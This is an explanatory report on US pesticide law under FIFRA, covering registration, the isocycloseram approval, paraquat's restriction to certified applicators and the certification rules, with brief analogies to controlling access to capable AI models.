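# US pesticide law (FIFRA) as a precedent for controlling access to capable AI models

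## What FIFRA requires of makers, sellers and users

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) is the main US law on the sale and use of pesticides, which include weedkillers, rat poisons and many disinfectants as well as insecticides. Congress first passed it in 1947 and rewrote most of it in 1972. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the Act, and the states do much of the day-to-day work. A company needs EPA's permission to sell a pesticide. Everyone who uses the product must follow its label, and only certified people, or those they supervise, may apply the most hazardous products.

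A government can limit the harm from a dangerous but useful product by examining it before sale, then refusing it or attaching conditions. It can also make rules for the people who use it. The pre-sale examiner has to guess what thousands of buyers will do, while rules for users are hard to enforce in a field where nobody is watching. FIFRA combines the two approaches, though unevenly. Fisher, Winik and colleagues (1994), in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, observe that the most complex duties fall on manufacturers, even though making a pesticide threatens the environment far less than using it does. They explain that, in practice, the manufacturer is where a regulator can exert control.

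Governments and developers face the same choice over capable AI models. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the thieves who exploit them. A government could require tests and a licence before release, punish harmful uses afterwards, or let only vetted people use the riskier capabilities, much as FIFRA does with the most hazardous pesticides. A pesticide maker can't monitor its product after shipping it, but a developer that keeps a model on its own servers and controls who uses it (structured access) can monitor use and cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, is in the same position as the pesticide maker, or a worse one, because a downloaded model never runs out. Few authors have compared FIFRA with AI regulation directly, and the parallel here is inferred from how the products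 work, not drawn from a published source.

### One container, from factory to field

FIFRA governs products such as a drum of concentrated insecticide that EPA has placed in the restricted category. The Act is in Title 7 of the U.S. Code, sections 136 to 136y. Lawyers also use the Act's own numbering, in which section 136a is "section 3" and section 136j is "section 12".

Section 136a, the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, bars anyone from distributing or selling a pesticide that EPA has not registered, with exceptions for such things as experimental permits and emergencies. A registration is EPA's licence for a pesticide product, and the company that obtains it is the registrant. The applicant files the complete formula, the proposed label, every claim it plans to make for the product and, where EPA asks for them, test results. It also requests general classification, restricted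 classification or both. The registration covers only the stated uses. EPA gives the example of a product registered for apples, which a grower may not legally use on grapes.

Whether a substance needs a registration depends more on its purpose than its chemistry. Bleach, for example, is a pesticide only when someone markets it as one. Section 136 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions*, defines a pesticide as any substance intended to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest, and also includes some products that regulate plant growth or strip leaves. The active ingredient is the component that has this effect, and companies may sell one active ingredient in many products. Under EPA's rules, collected in eCFR's *Pesticide Registration and Classification Procedures*, evidence of intent can include the seller's claims, the lack of any other significant commercial use, or the seller's knowledge of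 the buyer's plans.

Section 136e of the U.S. Code requires producers to register their factories, including those that make only the active ingredient. EPA assigns each factory a number, which must appear on the label. Every year, producers must report the types and amounts of pesticide they have made and sold. When EPA is preparing to halt sales, the producer must name the recipients of its product if the agency asks. Section 136k then allows EPA to order any of those recipients to stop selling, using or moving the stock.

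Under FIFRA, a pesticide's "label" is the text on its container or wrapping, while "labeling" also covers documents that accompany the product or that the label refers to. Directions in a booklet therefore bind the user as firmly as those on the label. A product is "misbranded", and so illegal to sell, if its labeling is false in any particular, lacks the directions and warnings needed to protect health and the environment, or omits the use classification. It is also misbranded if an ordinary person would be unlikely to read and understand the required text. For products highly toxic to people, section 136 requires a skull and crossbones, the word "poison" in red and a statement of practical treatment.

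Section 136f gives EPA and the state officers it designates access to records of pesticides in transit or storage, showing the quantity shipped, the dates, the sender and the recipient. Inspectors may not demand prices or financial data. Retailers must also keep records of their sales of restricted products, according to Fisher and colleagues.

Section 136j of the U.S. Code lists the dealer's other duties as unlawful acts. A dealer may not sell an unregistered or misbranded product, deface a label, make claims that differ substantially from those in the registration, or advertise a restricted product without giving its classification. Nor may a dealer supply a restricted product outside the terms of the restriction. In 1978 Congress added an exception that lets a dealer, under EPA regulations, sell to a person who holds no certificate if a certified applicator will apply the product. A dealer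 escapes the penalties for selling a defective product if the dealer bought it in good faith, in its unbroken package, and holds a signed guaranty that it was lawfully registered and complies with the Act. The guarantor faces the penalties instead.

Only a certified applicator, or someone under that person's direct supervision, may use a restricted-use pesticide. To be certified, a person must be found competent to handle such products by a public authority, usually a state, under section 136i of the U.S. Code, *Use of restricted use pesticides; applicators*. Private applicators are, broadly, farmers treating crops on land they own or rent, and the Act forbids EPA to require them to take an exam. Commercial applicators use restricted products for any other purpose, including for hire. A person working under direct supervision must be competent and must follow the instructions and control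 of a certified applicator, who must be available if needed but does not have to be on site unless the label requires it.

Every user of a registered pesticide, including a homeowner with a can of ant spray, must also follow its label. Section 136j makes it unlawful "to use any registered pesticide in a manner inconsistent with its labeling", and violators can face civil and criminal penalties. The law's definitions allow some departures from the label that are unlikely to add risk. Unless the label forbids it, a user may apply less than the stated dose, treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop, use an unlisted method of application, or mix the product with fertiliser. Applying more than the label allows or treating an unlisted crop is still a violation.

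Section 136i–1 requires certified applicators to record the product, amount, approximate date and location of each restricted-use application. They must keep the record for two years where the state has no rule of its own, and commercial applicators must give the customer a copy within 30 days. A health professional treating someone who may have been exposed can obtain the record promptly. This duty comes from a 1990 farm law that the Department of Agriculture enforces. FIFRA itself bars EPA from issuing regulations that make private applicators keep records or file reports, so EPA, which licenses the product, depends on the Department of Agriculture's rule to find out how farmers used it.

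### The risk-benefit test

EPA's decision to register a product depends on whether it will cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which the U.S. Code defines to include any risk to people or nature that is unreasonable in light of the pesticide's costs and benefits, whether economic, social or environmental. A product that can badly injure the person spraying it may therefore pass if growers benefit enough, and one with a modest hazard may fail if it offers little benefit. A pure safety test would instead reject every product above a set level of harm, however useful.

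The statute handles two matters separately from this general balance. Dietary risk from residues in food falls under a separate standard in food law, section 346a of Title 21, and FIFRA's clause on this risk contains no reference to costs or benefits. For public health pesticides, such as those used against disease-carrying insects, EPA must weigh the product's risks against the health risks of the diseases it would help control.

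Section 136a turns the test into four findings that EPA must make before it registers a product. The composition must support the claims, and the labeling must comply with the Act. The product must do its job without unreasonable adverse effects, and it must also not generally cause such effects "when used in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". Because of the last finding, EPA cannot assume that every buyer follows the directions. If growers are known to ignore a particular direction, EPA has to account for that in its assessment.

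EPA makes all these findings with any use restrictions already taken into account, so it can register a product too dangerous for open sale by counting on trained people to apply it. The agency must restrict a use if, without further controls, it may generally cause unreasonable adverse effects, including injury to the applicator. Where the danger is acute poisoning through the skin or lungs, the statute limits the use to certified applicators or people under their supervision. For other dangers EPA may choose different restrictions by regulation. Its classification rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Scope*, mentions limits on composition, packaging, distribution and the qualifications of the user. A single product can have both restricted and general uses. In practice EPA seldom uses the "general use" category and leaves unrestricted products unclassified. If certification is lax or people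 ignore the restrictions, the calculation that justified the registration no longer holds.

FIFRA requires less evidence of benefit than the definition suggests. EPA may waive efficacy data and register a product without determining that it works as claimed. It may not refuse a product for "lack of essentiality", so an applicant need not show that farmers lack an adequate alternative. Where two pesticides both qualify, EPA should not favour either under the statute. These provisions leave much of the judgment about usefulness to the market.

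Registration is also provisional. EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years, and if the balance of risks and benefits has shifted, it can begin cancellation, the procedure in section 136d for ending a registration. A poor result in the review does not remove the product unless EPA completes that procedure.

### From false labels to misuse, 1910 to 1972

Federal pesticide law began with the Insecticide Act of 1910, which, according to Fisher and colleagues, did little more than prohibit the sale of fraudulently labelled products. It set no specific standards for pesticides and did not require them to be registered.

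FIFRA replaced the Federal Insecticide Act of 1910 in 1947. The new law required labels that informed the user, allowed the government to seize products with inadequate labels, and made sellers register any pesticide that crossed state lines. The Department of Agriculture handled registration, but the Secretary could not refuse an application or cancel a registration, and had no mandate to consider environmental effects. A company that was told its product broke the law could insist on a "registration under protest" and keep selling. In 1964, Congress gave the Secretary power to refuse or cancel registrations, and to suspend them in the face of an imminent hazard. The newly created EPA took over the work in 1970.

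The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972 then changed the law's purpose. It directed EPA not to register pesticides that cause unreasonable adverse effects, extended registration to products sold within a single state, and required producers to register their production plants. It also regulated users for the first time. The restricted-use category and the present list of unlawful acts, which includes use inconsistent with the labeling, both date from this statute.

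The changes Congress made suggest why labels that bound only sellers had come to seem inadequate. Under the 1947 law, a company that shipped a mislabelled drum could lose it to seizure, but a farmer who sprayed three times the stated dose from a correctly labelled drum broke no rule in the Act. The 1964 powers let the government act against dangerous products, but cancelling a registration took the product away from careful users as well as careless ones. Congress then made the label binding on users, which addressed misuse like the farmer's, and created the restricted category, which gave EPA an option between open sale and a ban. Consistent with this reading, Congress told EPA in 1978 to consider restricting a product's use instead whenever it takes final action on a proposed cancellation.

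Applying the new test to pesticides already on the market proved difficult. The 1972 Act gave EPA four years to re-examine every existing registration. The agency missed that deadline, and in 1978 Congress replaced the deadline with an instruction to proceed as quickly as practicable. By 1988 little had been done, and Congress enacted a detailed programme, with fees to pay for it and a new nine-year timetable for the older active ingredients.

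### Who runs the system, and how large it is

EPA controls the product and its label, and the states handle most of what happens afterwards. They certify applicators under EPA-approved plans, and the U.S. Code's *State cooperation, aid, and training* (section 136u) authorises federal money for up to half the cost of training and certification. Under the Code's *State primary enforcement responsibility* (section 136w–1), a state with adequate laws and procedures has first responsibility for dealing with violations by users. EPA passes significant complaints to the state and may step in if the state has not begun appropriate enforcement within 30 days. A state may also restrict sale or use more tightly than EPA does, or register extra uses of a product for special local needs. It may not permit what federal law prohibits or impose its own labeling requirements. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved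 Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* recounts how the Supreme Court extended the bar on state labeling requirements in 2026 to cover lawsuits over missing warnings.

The best recent count of certified applicators is 1 million as of May 2025, from AAPCO's *FIFRA Roadmap 2.0* (2025), a one-page chart by the national association of the state officials who certify most of them. Product counts are less reliable. PolicyRisk's *Pesticide Regulation (FIFRA)* (2026), a reference page updated in May 2026, gives a figure of about 18,000 registered products but cites no source, so it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at most. EPA publishes a running list of active restricted-use registrations. In 2008, the agency's *Restricted-Use Pesticides* page put these products at about a quarter of all pesticides used, but that share of use cannot be converted into a number of products.

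For fiscal years 2023 to 2027, Congress directed EPA to collect an average of $42 million a year in maintenance fees from companies that hold registrations. Those fees and the separate charges for registration applications cover about a third of the pesticide programme, and Congress appropriates the rest. This implies total funding of more than $126 million a year if EPA meets the target.

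## How a new pesticide gets registered: isocycloseram

Isocycloseram is an insecticide that kills insects by overexciting their nervous systems. The agrochemical company Syngenta applied to register it on 24 June 2021, and on 20 November 2025 EPA (2025) announced that it had registered ten products containing it. One is the technical material, and the others include crop sprays, seed coatings, a spray for termites and bed bugs, and a cockroach gel. The agency found serious hazards to bees and aquatic life and dealt with them mainly by changing the label (EPA, *Memorandum Supporting Final Decision to Approve Registration for the New Active Ingredient*, 2026).

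### Trials, studies and who pays for them

A company may not sell an unregistered pesticide, but it needs results from field trials to register one. FIFRA therefore lets EPA issue an experimental use permit (section 136c) when the applicant needs it to collect data for registration. The permit limits how much product the company may use, where and for how long. Food from the treated plots can't be sold unless EPA has already set a legal residue limit for it. EPA presumes that tests on ten acres of land or less need no permit.

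EPA's rules then require studies based on how people will use the product, and an insecticide for food crops needs many. For isocycloseram, these included single-dose tests by mouth, skin and inhalation, longer feeding studies in rats, mice and dogs, and tests for cancer, nerve damage and genetic mutation. Other studies tested for harm to unborn rats and rabbits and to rats bred over two generations. Chemists traced how the substance breaks down in soil and water and identified 24 major breakdown products. There were also tests on fish, birds, bees, plants and aquatic invertebrates. Crop trials and livestock feeding studies measured the residues left in food. EPA set legal limits for those residues in *Isocycloseram; Pesticide Tolerances* (2025), on the same day it registered the products.

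The applicant pays for all of this, and in return FIFRA gives it some protection from competitors. For the first ten years, a rival generally needs the applicant's permission to rely on its studies for a new active ingredient, and for some time after that the rival must offer to pay for them. The consultancy AgbioInvestor estimated in 2024 that bringing a new active ingredient to market costs about $300 million and takes about 12 years from first synthesis to first sale. The trade body CropLife International commissioned the estimate, so it is not independent. It also covers discovery and work for other countries' regulators, as well as the studies EPA requires.

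### The fee and the clock

Since 2004, applicants have paid EPA a fee for each application, and in return the agency has had a statutory deadline. When Syngenta applied, the fee for an ordinary new active ingredient used on food was between $750,000 and $800,000, and EPA had 24 months to decide. The isocycloseram decision took 1,610 days, or nearly four years and five months.

Such delays are normal. EPA finished 65% of its fee-based applications late in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026). In one category of new active ingredients, eight decisions took an average of 1,509 days when 548 were allowed. Applicants don't get a registration by default when EPA misses the deadline, so they bear the burden of the delay. Farm trade groups complain of products that have passed EPA's scientific review and are still waiting,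 some more than two years past the deadline.

Part of the problem is a lack of money. FIFRA ordinarily forbids EPA to charge application fees if Congress appropriates less than $166 million for the pesticide programme, so that fees don't replace public funding. Congress provided about $138 million for 2025 but let the agency collect the fees anyway. The programme's staff fell from the equivalent of 761 full-time employees in 2004 to 553 in 2025, although EPA has since lent it more than a hundred people from elsewhere in the agency.

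EPA rarely denies an application outright, and in fiscal 2025 it denied none. It closed 18 with a "do not grant" decision, which ends the fee-paying stage but leaves the application open for the company to fix. Companies withdrew 106 during review. EPA therefore exercises most of its control through the terms it sets when it approves a pesticide.

### From a bee study to a sentence on the label

The hazard to honey bees shows how EPA arrives at those terms. In repeated feeding tests, adult bees showed no adverse effect at 0.0028 micrograms of isocycloseram a day, but their mortality rose by 15% at 0.0042 micrograms. Larvae were about as sensitive, and 79% fewer of them emerged as adults at 0.011 micrograms a day.

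EPA turns such results into a "risk quotient" by dividing the exposure it expects in the field by the dose from the toxicity test. For long-term exposure, it uses the highest dose that did no observed harm and treats any quotient above 1 as a concern. EPA's computer model gave quotients of 310 to 1,537 for adult bees. When EPA replaced the model's exposure estimates with residues measured in field studies, the highest quotient fell to 56, still far above 1.

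Other studies were more reassuring. Bees died in whole-colony trials, but the colonies suffered no prolonged damage over several brood cycles. Residues on leaves lost most of their contact toxicity in under three hours. Plants do not carry isocycloseram from their leaves into pollen or nectar. On this evidence, the main danger is spraying open flowers or the bees visiting them, which a rule about when to spray can address.

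For apples, pears, stone fruit and tree nuts, the label reads "DO NOT apply 3 days prior to flowering", and the ban runs until flowering ends. A grower who sprays an apple orchard in blossom breaks federal law. Crops that flower for many weeks got a weaker rule, because a ban throughout bloom would keep growers from using the product for much of the season. Growers may spray flowering cotton and soybeans before 10 a.m. or after 3 p.m., or at any hour if the temperature is 50°F or less. They may spray flowering melons, cucumbers and related crops from two hours before sunset until two hours after sunrise, with the same exception for cold weather.

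The evidence supports the rule less well for cotton than for apples. A cotton grower who finishes spraying at 9.55 a.m. has complied, though the residue could remain toxic to bees into the late morning. EPA accepted that risk for crops where it judged a new insecticide especially useful.

EPA used the same method to set different label terms for workers. Isocycloseram damaged the testes of rats, and EPA wanted workers' exposure to stay at least 100 times below the highest dose that did not. This margin allows a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people. The margin was below 100 for people who commercially coat canola, sesame and mustard seed or clean the equipment. Syngenta agreed to lower the amount applied to the seed, and the label requires chemical-resistant gloves.

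### Bargaining, comment and the decision

EPA and the applicant negotiate the label. Besides cutting doses, Syngenta dropped onion seed and every crop in the canola group except canola from its application. EPA banned spraying from aircraft except on corn, cotton, potatoes and soybeans, and limited the corn and soybean uses to certain states. It made these exceptions because tall crops or wet ground can keep tractors out of a field when insects attack.

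The public had two chances to comment. EPA's notices of the application in March 2022 drew one comment each. Its May 2025 proposal, published with its risk assessments, drew 275. The ARA (2025), which represents farm suppliers, welcomed a product that kills insects resistant to older pesticides. Public water agencies warned that isocycloseram could pass through sewage treatment plants into rivers (Heller 2025, *EPA notes risks to water and fish with pesticide approval*). EPA classes the substance as highly toxic to fish, but expected concentrations low enough to keep the risk quotients for fish well below its level of concern.

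Some of the sharpest criticism came from former EPA staff and appointees. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Registration of Pesticides Containing Isocycloseram* (2025), which draws on more than 650 of them, called the health assessment incomplete and the labeling confusing, and suggested QR codes to make the instructions easier to find.

The complaint about the labeling is understandable. Before spraying most outdoor crops, a grower must check an EPA website to see whether extra limits apply to the field to protect endangered species. The grower must then choose enough runoff measures from an online menu to earn two points in most places and up to six in some protected areas. Aerial spraying requires a 300-foot downwind buffer, which other measures can reduce to zero. This flexibility suits farms that differ in slope, soil and equipment, but it also means that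 the container label no longer includes all the binding requirements.

EPA acknowledged that risks to aquatic invertebrates, such as shrimp and insect larvae, would remain even with the label measures, but it approved isocycloseram because it judged the benefits greater. Its highest estimate of long-term risk to these animals was 413 times the level of concern. The agency estimated that the label measures would reduce the risk about tenfold, which would leave a worst case of around 40 times that level. For most of isocycloseram's sprayed uses, no registered competitor works the same way, so farmers can slow the spread of resistance by alternating it with other insecticides.

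Endangered species law required a separate review. EPA concluded that isocycloseram was likely to harm individual members of 1,082 of the 1,735 species it assessed. It predicted that seven species would still be at risk of jeopardy, meaning a threat to the species' survival, even with the general measures on the label. It wrote local restrictions for those seven, using maps that Syngenta drew up with the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that often opposes pesticide approvals. EPA registered the products before the federal wildlife agencies had made their own findings, and says it will change the labels if those agencies ask for more protections.

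### Conditional registrations and emergency exemptions

EPA gave isocycloseram an unconditional registration because it considered the data complete. FIFRA also lets the agency approve a product before all the data are in, through a conditional registration. EPA can conditionally register a product that closely resembles one already on the market, or a new use of an existing pesticide, if this would not significantly increase the risk. It may also conditionally register a new active ingredient when the company has not had time to finish a required study, provided that use in the meantime serves the public interest and causes no unreasonable harm. If the company fails to deliver the study, EPA can cancel the registration.

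Nobody has a reliable count of how often EPA registers pesticides conditionally. In 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counted about 65% of some 16,000 active products as conditionally registered. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found EPA's records too poor to establish the total. EPA now publishes a spreadsheet of every new pesticide it has conditionally registered since October 1999, with the date each missing study was due and whether EPA received it. The spreadsheet leaves out the more routine conditional approvals of products similar to ones already registered.

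Under section 136p, a state or federal agency can ask EPA for an emergency exemption, which temporarily allows an unregistered use when an outbreak threatens serious losses or public health and registered products cannot control it. Most exemptions last up to a year. In a crisis, the state may authorise the use at once and seek approval afterwards. Only government agencies can apply, so a manufacturer cannot use this route alone, though it may gain sales from it.

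### Duties after approval

A registrant that learns of harm from its product must report it to EPA. The duty covers new studies as well as poisonings and wildlife deaths, and the company has 15 days to report a human death. A farm worker or doctor who sees the harm has no such duty under FIFRA, so the system depends on someone telling the company or EPA.

In July 2023 EPA put ten years of these reports online, and it adds new ones each month. Users can search by product and county, but companies may submit some categories of report as totals, with no account of what happened. A separate programme records poisonings at work in 12 states. EPA had set aside $470,000 for it in 2025 but did not pay because of uncertainty at the health department that runs it. EPA also struggles to relate the number of incidents to the amount of pesticide used. California collects records of all agricultural use,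 but EPA relies on surveys for most of the country, some of which it buys from commercial firms.

The 15-year registration review is the more thorough check because it covers new science and new uses. EPA was due to finish the first round by 1 October 2022 but did not. It blamed the pandemic, litigation, scientific complexity and late data from registrants (EPA 2023), and Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026.

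EPA was also at risk of missing the second deadline. On 30 September 2025, with a year left, it had issued decisions in 639 of 799 cases, each covering one pesticide or a related group, leaving 160 to finish. Judging by the percentages it published in April 2023, it had completed only about 30 cases in the two and a half years since, so finishing on time would have required a pace many times faster. EPA did issue some decisions just before the deadline. *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (Aidala, 2026) describes one from 28 September 2026 on a growth regulator for sprouting mung beans, for which EPA found no risks. Pesticides stay on sale even when their reviews are overdue.

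The completed reviews have led to many changes, but years can pass between a finding of risk and a change to the product's label. By an earlier EPA count, 140 of 582 decisions led to the cancellation of some or all uses. In its 2025 report, the agency listed 392 cases that needed new measures to reduce risk, but companies had fully carried out the measures in only 89 of them. Many of the 639 decisions are also "interim", because EPA has yet to complete its work on endangered species.

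### Evidence from the applicant

The main objection to this system is that the company with the most to gain from approval chooses the laboratory, pays it and submits the results. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the largest toxicity-testing firms in the United States, faked results in studies that supported many pesticides, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former executives.

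EPA responded by setting standards for good laboratory practice. Laboratories must write a protocol in advance, keep the raw data and specimens, and have staff outside the study check the work. EPA can inspect the laboratory, audit a study and reject it. These rules make fraud harder to commit and easier to discover. Company-funded studies can also produce unwelcome results. In the isocycloseram file, such studies found damage to rats' testes and deaths among bee larvae.

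Laboratory audits do less to resolve questions of judgment. The main studies of unborn rats and rabbits stopped at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, well below the maximum dose in EPA's guidelines. EPA accepted that higher doses might show that the young are especially sensitive, but it considered the concern low because preliminary studies had already found effects on the mothers at similar doses. It also removed the extra tenfold safety margin for children, which food law requires unless the data justify a smaller one. Both decisions may be sound, but they would be open to dispute even if the laboratory were perfectly honest. Much of the former EPA staff's criticism concerned judgments like these.

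EPA can order a registrant to produce more data at any time and suspend the registration if it refuses, but the data can arrive late, as some studies in registration review have. Foreign regulators provide another check. EPA shared the isocycloseram review with Canada, where Health Canada's *Proposed Registration Decision* (2026) followed EPA's approval. A second team may catch errors in interpretation, but it was reading largely the same company studies. The objection therefore still applies, though more narrowly, because the safeguards work reasonably well against invented results but much less well against a study design that leaves out an awkward question.

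### The dispute over "forever chemicals"

Critics also called isocycloseram a "forever chemical", the popular name for PFAS (perfluoroalkyl and polyfluoroalkyl substances). These compounds contain carbon-fluorine bonds that are very hard to break, and some persist in water and human blood for years. Isocycloseram counts as a PFAS under some definitions but not others.

Many critics prefer the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts as PFAS nearly any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom in a chain. Isocycloseram qualifies because it has a trifluoromethyl group, a single carbon carrying three fluorines. EPA's toxic chemicals office uses a working definition that requires one of three larger structures, each with at least two fluorinated carbons, and isocycloseram has none of them. EPA instead describes it as a pesticide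 that "contains a fluorinated carbon". *Definition Critical* (Twaddell, 2026) points out that three more active ingredients that EPA approved on 30 June 2026 are PFAS under some definitions but not EPA's.

Supporters of the broad definition argue that a molecule with one such carbon can still leave fluorinated fragments that last a very long time. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Approving ‘Forever Chemical’ Pesticide Trifludimoxazin* (2026) makes this case against one of the June approvals, a weedkiller that it says takes years to decades to break down. Defenders of the narrow definition reply that the broad one covers substances that behave very differently, including many medicines, and that regulators should judge each on its own data.

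For isocycloseram those data are mixed. Half of it disappeared from soil in 56 to 293 days in laboratory tests, and from oxygenated water in 10 to 37 days. It builds up in fish less than its chemistry would suggest. "Forever" is therefore a poor description of the insecticide itself, but these half-lives do not show how long its fluorinated breakdown products last. EPA included several of those products in its ecological assessment.

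The definition has no direct effect on registration, which under FIFRA depends on whether a pesticide has unreasonable adverse effects, not on its chemical class. It matters more in Maine and Minnesota, which use the one-carbon definition in laws that will restrict PFAS pesticides in the 2030s. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Approves Its Fifth ‘Forever Chemical’ Pesticide* (2026) counts five such pesticides approved by the administration as of July 2026. In late August the Center and two other groups asked a federal appeals court to review the approval of the fifth, trifludimoxazin.

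## Paraquat: a product only certified applicators may use

EPA dealt with isocycloseram's hazards mainly through directions on the label. For paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill a person with one small sip, the agency also limits who may handle the product. Growers spray it to clear weeds before planting crops such as corn and soybeans, and to dry out cotton plants before harvest. It has been sold in the US since 1964. There is no antidote, and EPA allows no household uses, according to its web page *Paraquat Dichloride*.

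### When EPA restricts a pesticide

EPA must make four findings before it restricts a product to certified applicators (40 CFR 152.170, 2018). First, the product crosses a set threshold of toxicity, or other evidence shows a serious hazard that restriction could reduce. Second, better labeling would not adequately address the hazard. Third, restriction would lower the risk. Fourth, it would lower the risk by more than it lowers the benefits.

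Several thresholds use the LD50, the single dose per kilogram of body weight that kills half of the test animals. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. For inhalation, the rule uses the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half of the animals, based on four hours of exposure. A product that crosses any one threshold becomes a candidate for restriction.

| Hazard | Products for homes and institutions | All other products |
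|---|---|---|
| Swallowing | LD50 of 1.5 g/kg or less, as diluted for use | LD50 of 50 mg/kg or less, as sold |
| Skin contact | LD50 of 2,000 mg/kg or less, as sold | LD50 of 200 mg/kg or less as sold, or 16 g/kg or less as diluted |
| Breathing | LC50 of 0.5 mg per litre or less | LC50 of 0.05 mg per litre or less |
| Eye damage | Corrosive, or effects lasting more than 7 days | Corrosive, or effects lasting more than 21 days |
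| Skin damage | Corrosive, or severe irritation at 72 hours | Corrosive |

If people were as sensitive as the test animals, an LD50 of 50 mg/kg would mean that 3.5 grams, less than a teaspoonful, could kill a 70-kilogram adult. The thresholds for household products cover much milder poisons, presumably because children and untrained people are more likely to come across these products.

A product can also qualify if it may cause people significant chronic or delayed harm when they use it as the label directs or as they commonly do. For wildlife, a product usually qualifies if its residue reaches one-fifth of the lethal level in an animal's food or one-tenth in water. EPA may also consider accident history, which is why it restricted the use of the insecticide aldicarb on ornamental plants.

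The agency then asks whether a better label would be enough. It is enough only if users can follow it without special training or equipment, minor mistakes do little harm, the product causes little delayed or indirect damage, and common practice does not undermine the directions. Paraquat would be unlikely to meet the condition on minor mistakes, because a small amount left in the wrong container can kill someone.

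EPA has no formula for comparing risks and benefits. Restricting a product shuts out growers who do not get certified, and the others must spend time and money on certification. EPA could therefore decline to restrict a fairly hazardous product if restricting it would exclude many careful users and prevent few injuries.

In the preamble to its revised certification rule, EPA (2017) said that about 900 products, or 5% of those registered, were restricted. It also said it had no reliable data on how much people use these products compared with others, which casts doubt on its 2008 statement that restricted products made up about a quarter of use.

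### Getting and keeping a certificate

EPA sets the minimum standards for certification, and every state runs its own programme, as do four tribes and four other federal agencies.

A commercial applicator must pass at least two written exams. One covers general knowledge, such as reading labels, calculating doses, wearing protective equipment and handling spills. The others cover each category of work the applicator plans to do, such as treating crops, forests, lawns or buildings. EPA expects the exams to be proctored and closed-book, and the state must check each candidate's identity.

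A private applicator, such as a farmer, can take a training course instead of an exam, because FIFRA bars EPA from requiring an exam, though states may. EPA thinks private and commercial applicators need comparable skills, since both can buy the same products. The different requirements therefore come from Congress and don't reflect a difference in how dangerous the products are.

| Requirement | Private applicators | Commercial applicators |
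|---|---|---|
| Proof of competence | Written exam or training course | Written exams, general and by category |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| Renewal | At least every five years | At least every five years |
| Youngest worker they may supervise | 18, or 16 for close family in farm work | 18 |
| Records of supervised workers' training | EPA may not require them | Required |
| Average extra cost of the 2017 rule | About $25 a year | About $46 a year |

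To renew a certificate, the applicator takes further exams or training, as the state decides. EPA sets no minimum number of hours. It had proposed that certificates last at most three years and that renewal require a fixed amount of continuing education. After receiving more than 700 comments, it set the limit at five years and left the content to the states.

Uncertified workers under supervision need safety training every year, unless they qualify in another way the rule accepts. The supervisor must hold a certificate for that type of work, give the workers a copy of the labeling and make sure they can reach the supervisor immediately. Even so, EPA observed that many of these workers work far from their supervisors and with considerable independence. It identified six cases between 2006 and 2010 in which uncertified workers suffered severe harm from restricted products, largely because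 they did not understand the risks or the directions.

Dealers make the last check before a restricted product leaves the shop. State plans must require them to record every such sale and keep the record for at least two years. The record identifies the buyer and lists the certificate's number, issuer, expiry date and categories, along with the product, quantity and date of sale. Dealers need to see the certificate to complete the record, so keeping records also prompts them to check credentials. If an uncertified person collects the product for a certified applicator, the dealer records both people.

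These records show who bought a drum of paraquat but not who handled it afterwards. Similarly, an AI company could verify an account holder's identity without knowing who ends up using the account, though this comparison is an inference, not a claim from the pesticide literature.

### EPA's case for the 2017 rule

Much of this system is recent. Before 2017, EPA had made no major change to its certification rule since 1978. It proposed a revision in 1990 but lacked the resources to finish it, and state requirements diverged. By 2017, almost 90% of states held private applicators to standards comparable to the general standards for commercial applicators, while several still let candidates bring reference books into the exam.

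The 2017 rule introduced the federal minimum age, the five-year limit and specific training for supervised workers. It expanded the list of skills that private applicators must show and stopped letting people who could not read qualify for a single product through an oral exam. It also created separate categories for especially risky work, including spraying from aircraft and fumigating soil. States had three years to submit new plans, and EPA had up to two more years to review them.

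To estimate the benefits of the new requirements, EPA looked at illnesses from 2008 to 2011 in a federal database of workplace poisonings. It found 478 possible accidental cases involving restricted products. It excluded some of them, including 32 paraquat cases that it left out because it was planning separate measures for that chemical. EPA's reviewers judged that the requirements would have prevented 196 (54%) of the remaining 366 cases and might have prevented another 51 (14%).

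EPA concluded that the rule could prevent 157 to 198 acute illnesses a year, which implies that it applied those percentages to about 290 reported illnesses. It valued the savings in medical bills and lost wages at $13.2 million to $24.3 million a year. The rule would cost $31.3 million a year, of which commercial applicators would pay $16.2 million, private applicators $8.6 million and the states and other certifying bodies $6.5 million.

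The benefits that EPA could price were therefore smaller than the costs. The agency argued that the total benefits would exceed the costs, because the rule would also reduce chronic illness and damage to wildlife, and because many poisonings go unreported. It cited studies that estimated underreporting at 20% to 95%. If 20% of cases went unreported, the priced benefits would rise to at most about $30 million, just short of the cost. If half went unreported, they would be between $26 million and $49 million.

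The case for the rule depends heavily on how many poisonings the database misses. It also depends on the reviewers' judgment that training would have changed what people did. That judgment is easier to accept when a worker didn't know the correct procedure than when someone knew it and ignored it, which seems to have happened often with paraquat.

### Poisonings that certification did not prevent

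Between 2000 and 2016, 17 people died after swallowing paraquat by accident, according to EPA's *Paraquat Dichloride Training for Certified Applicators*. Three of the deaths involved children. In these cases someone had illegally poured the weedkiller into a drinks container, and the victim later mistook it for a drink. Three more people died in the same period after getting paraquat on their skin or in their eyes while working with it.

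Paraquat was already a restricted product under FIFRA, and its label prohibited users from putting it into food or drink containers. An exam can establish that an applicator knows this rule, but it can't stop the applicator, or anyone else with access to the paraquat, from pouring some into a bottle. The person who drinks from the bottle may never have seen the label.

These deaths are only part of the total. EPA cites a poison-centre count of 50 people killed by paraquat, at least 12 of whom accidentally drank it from a beverage container.

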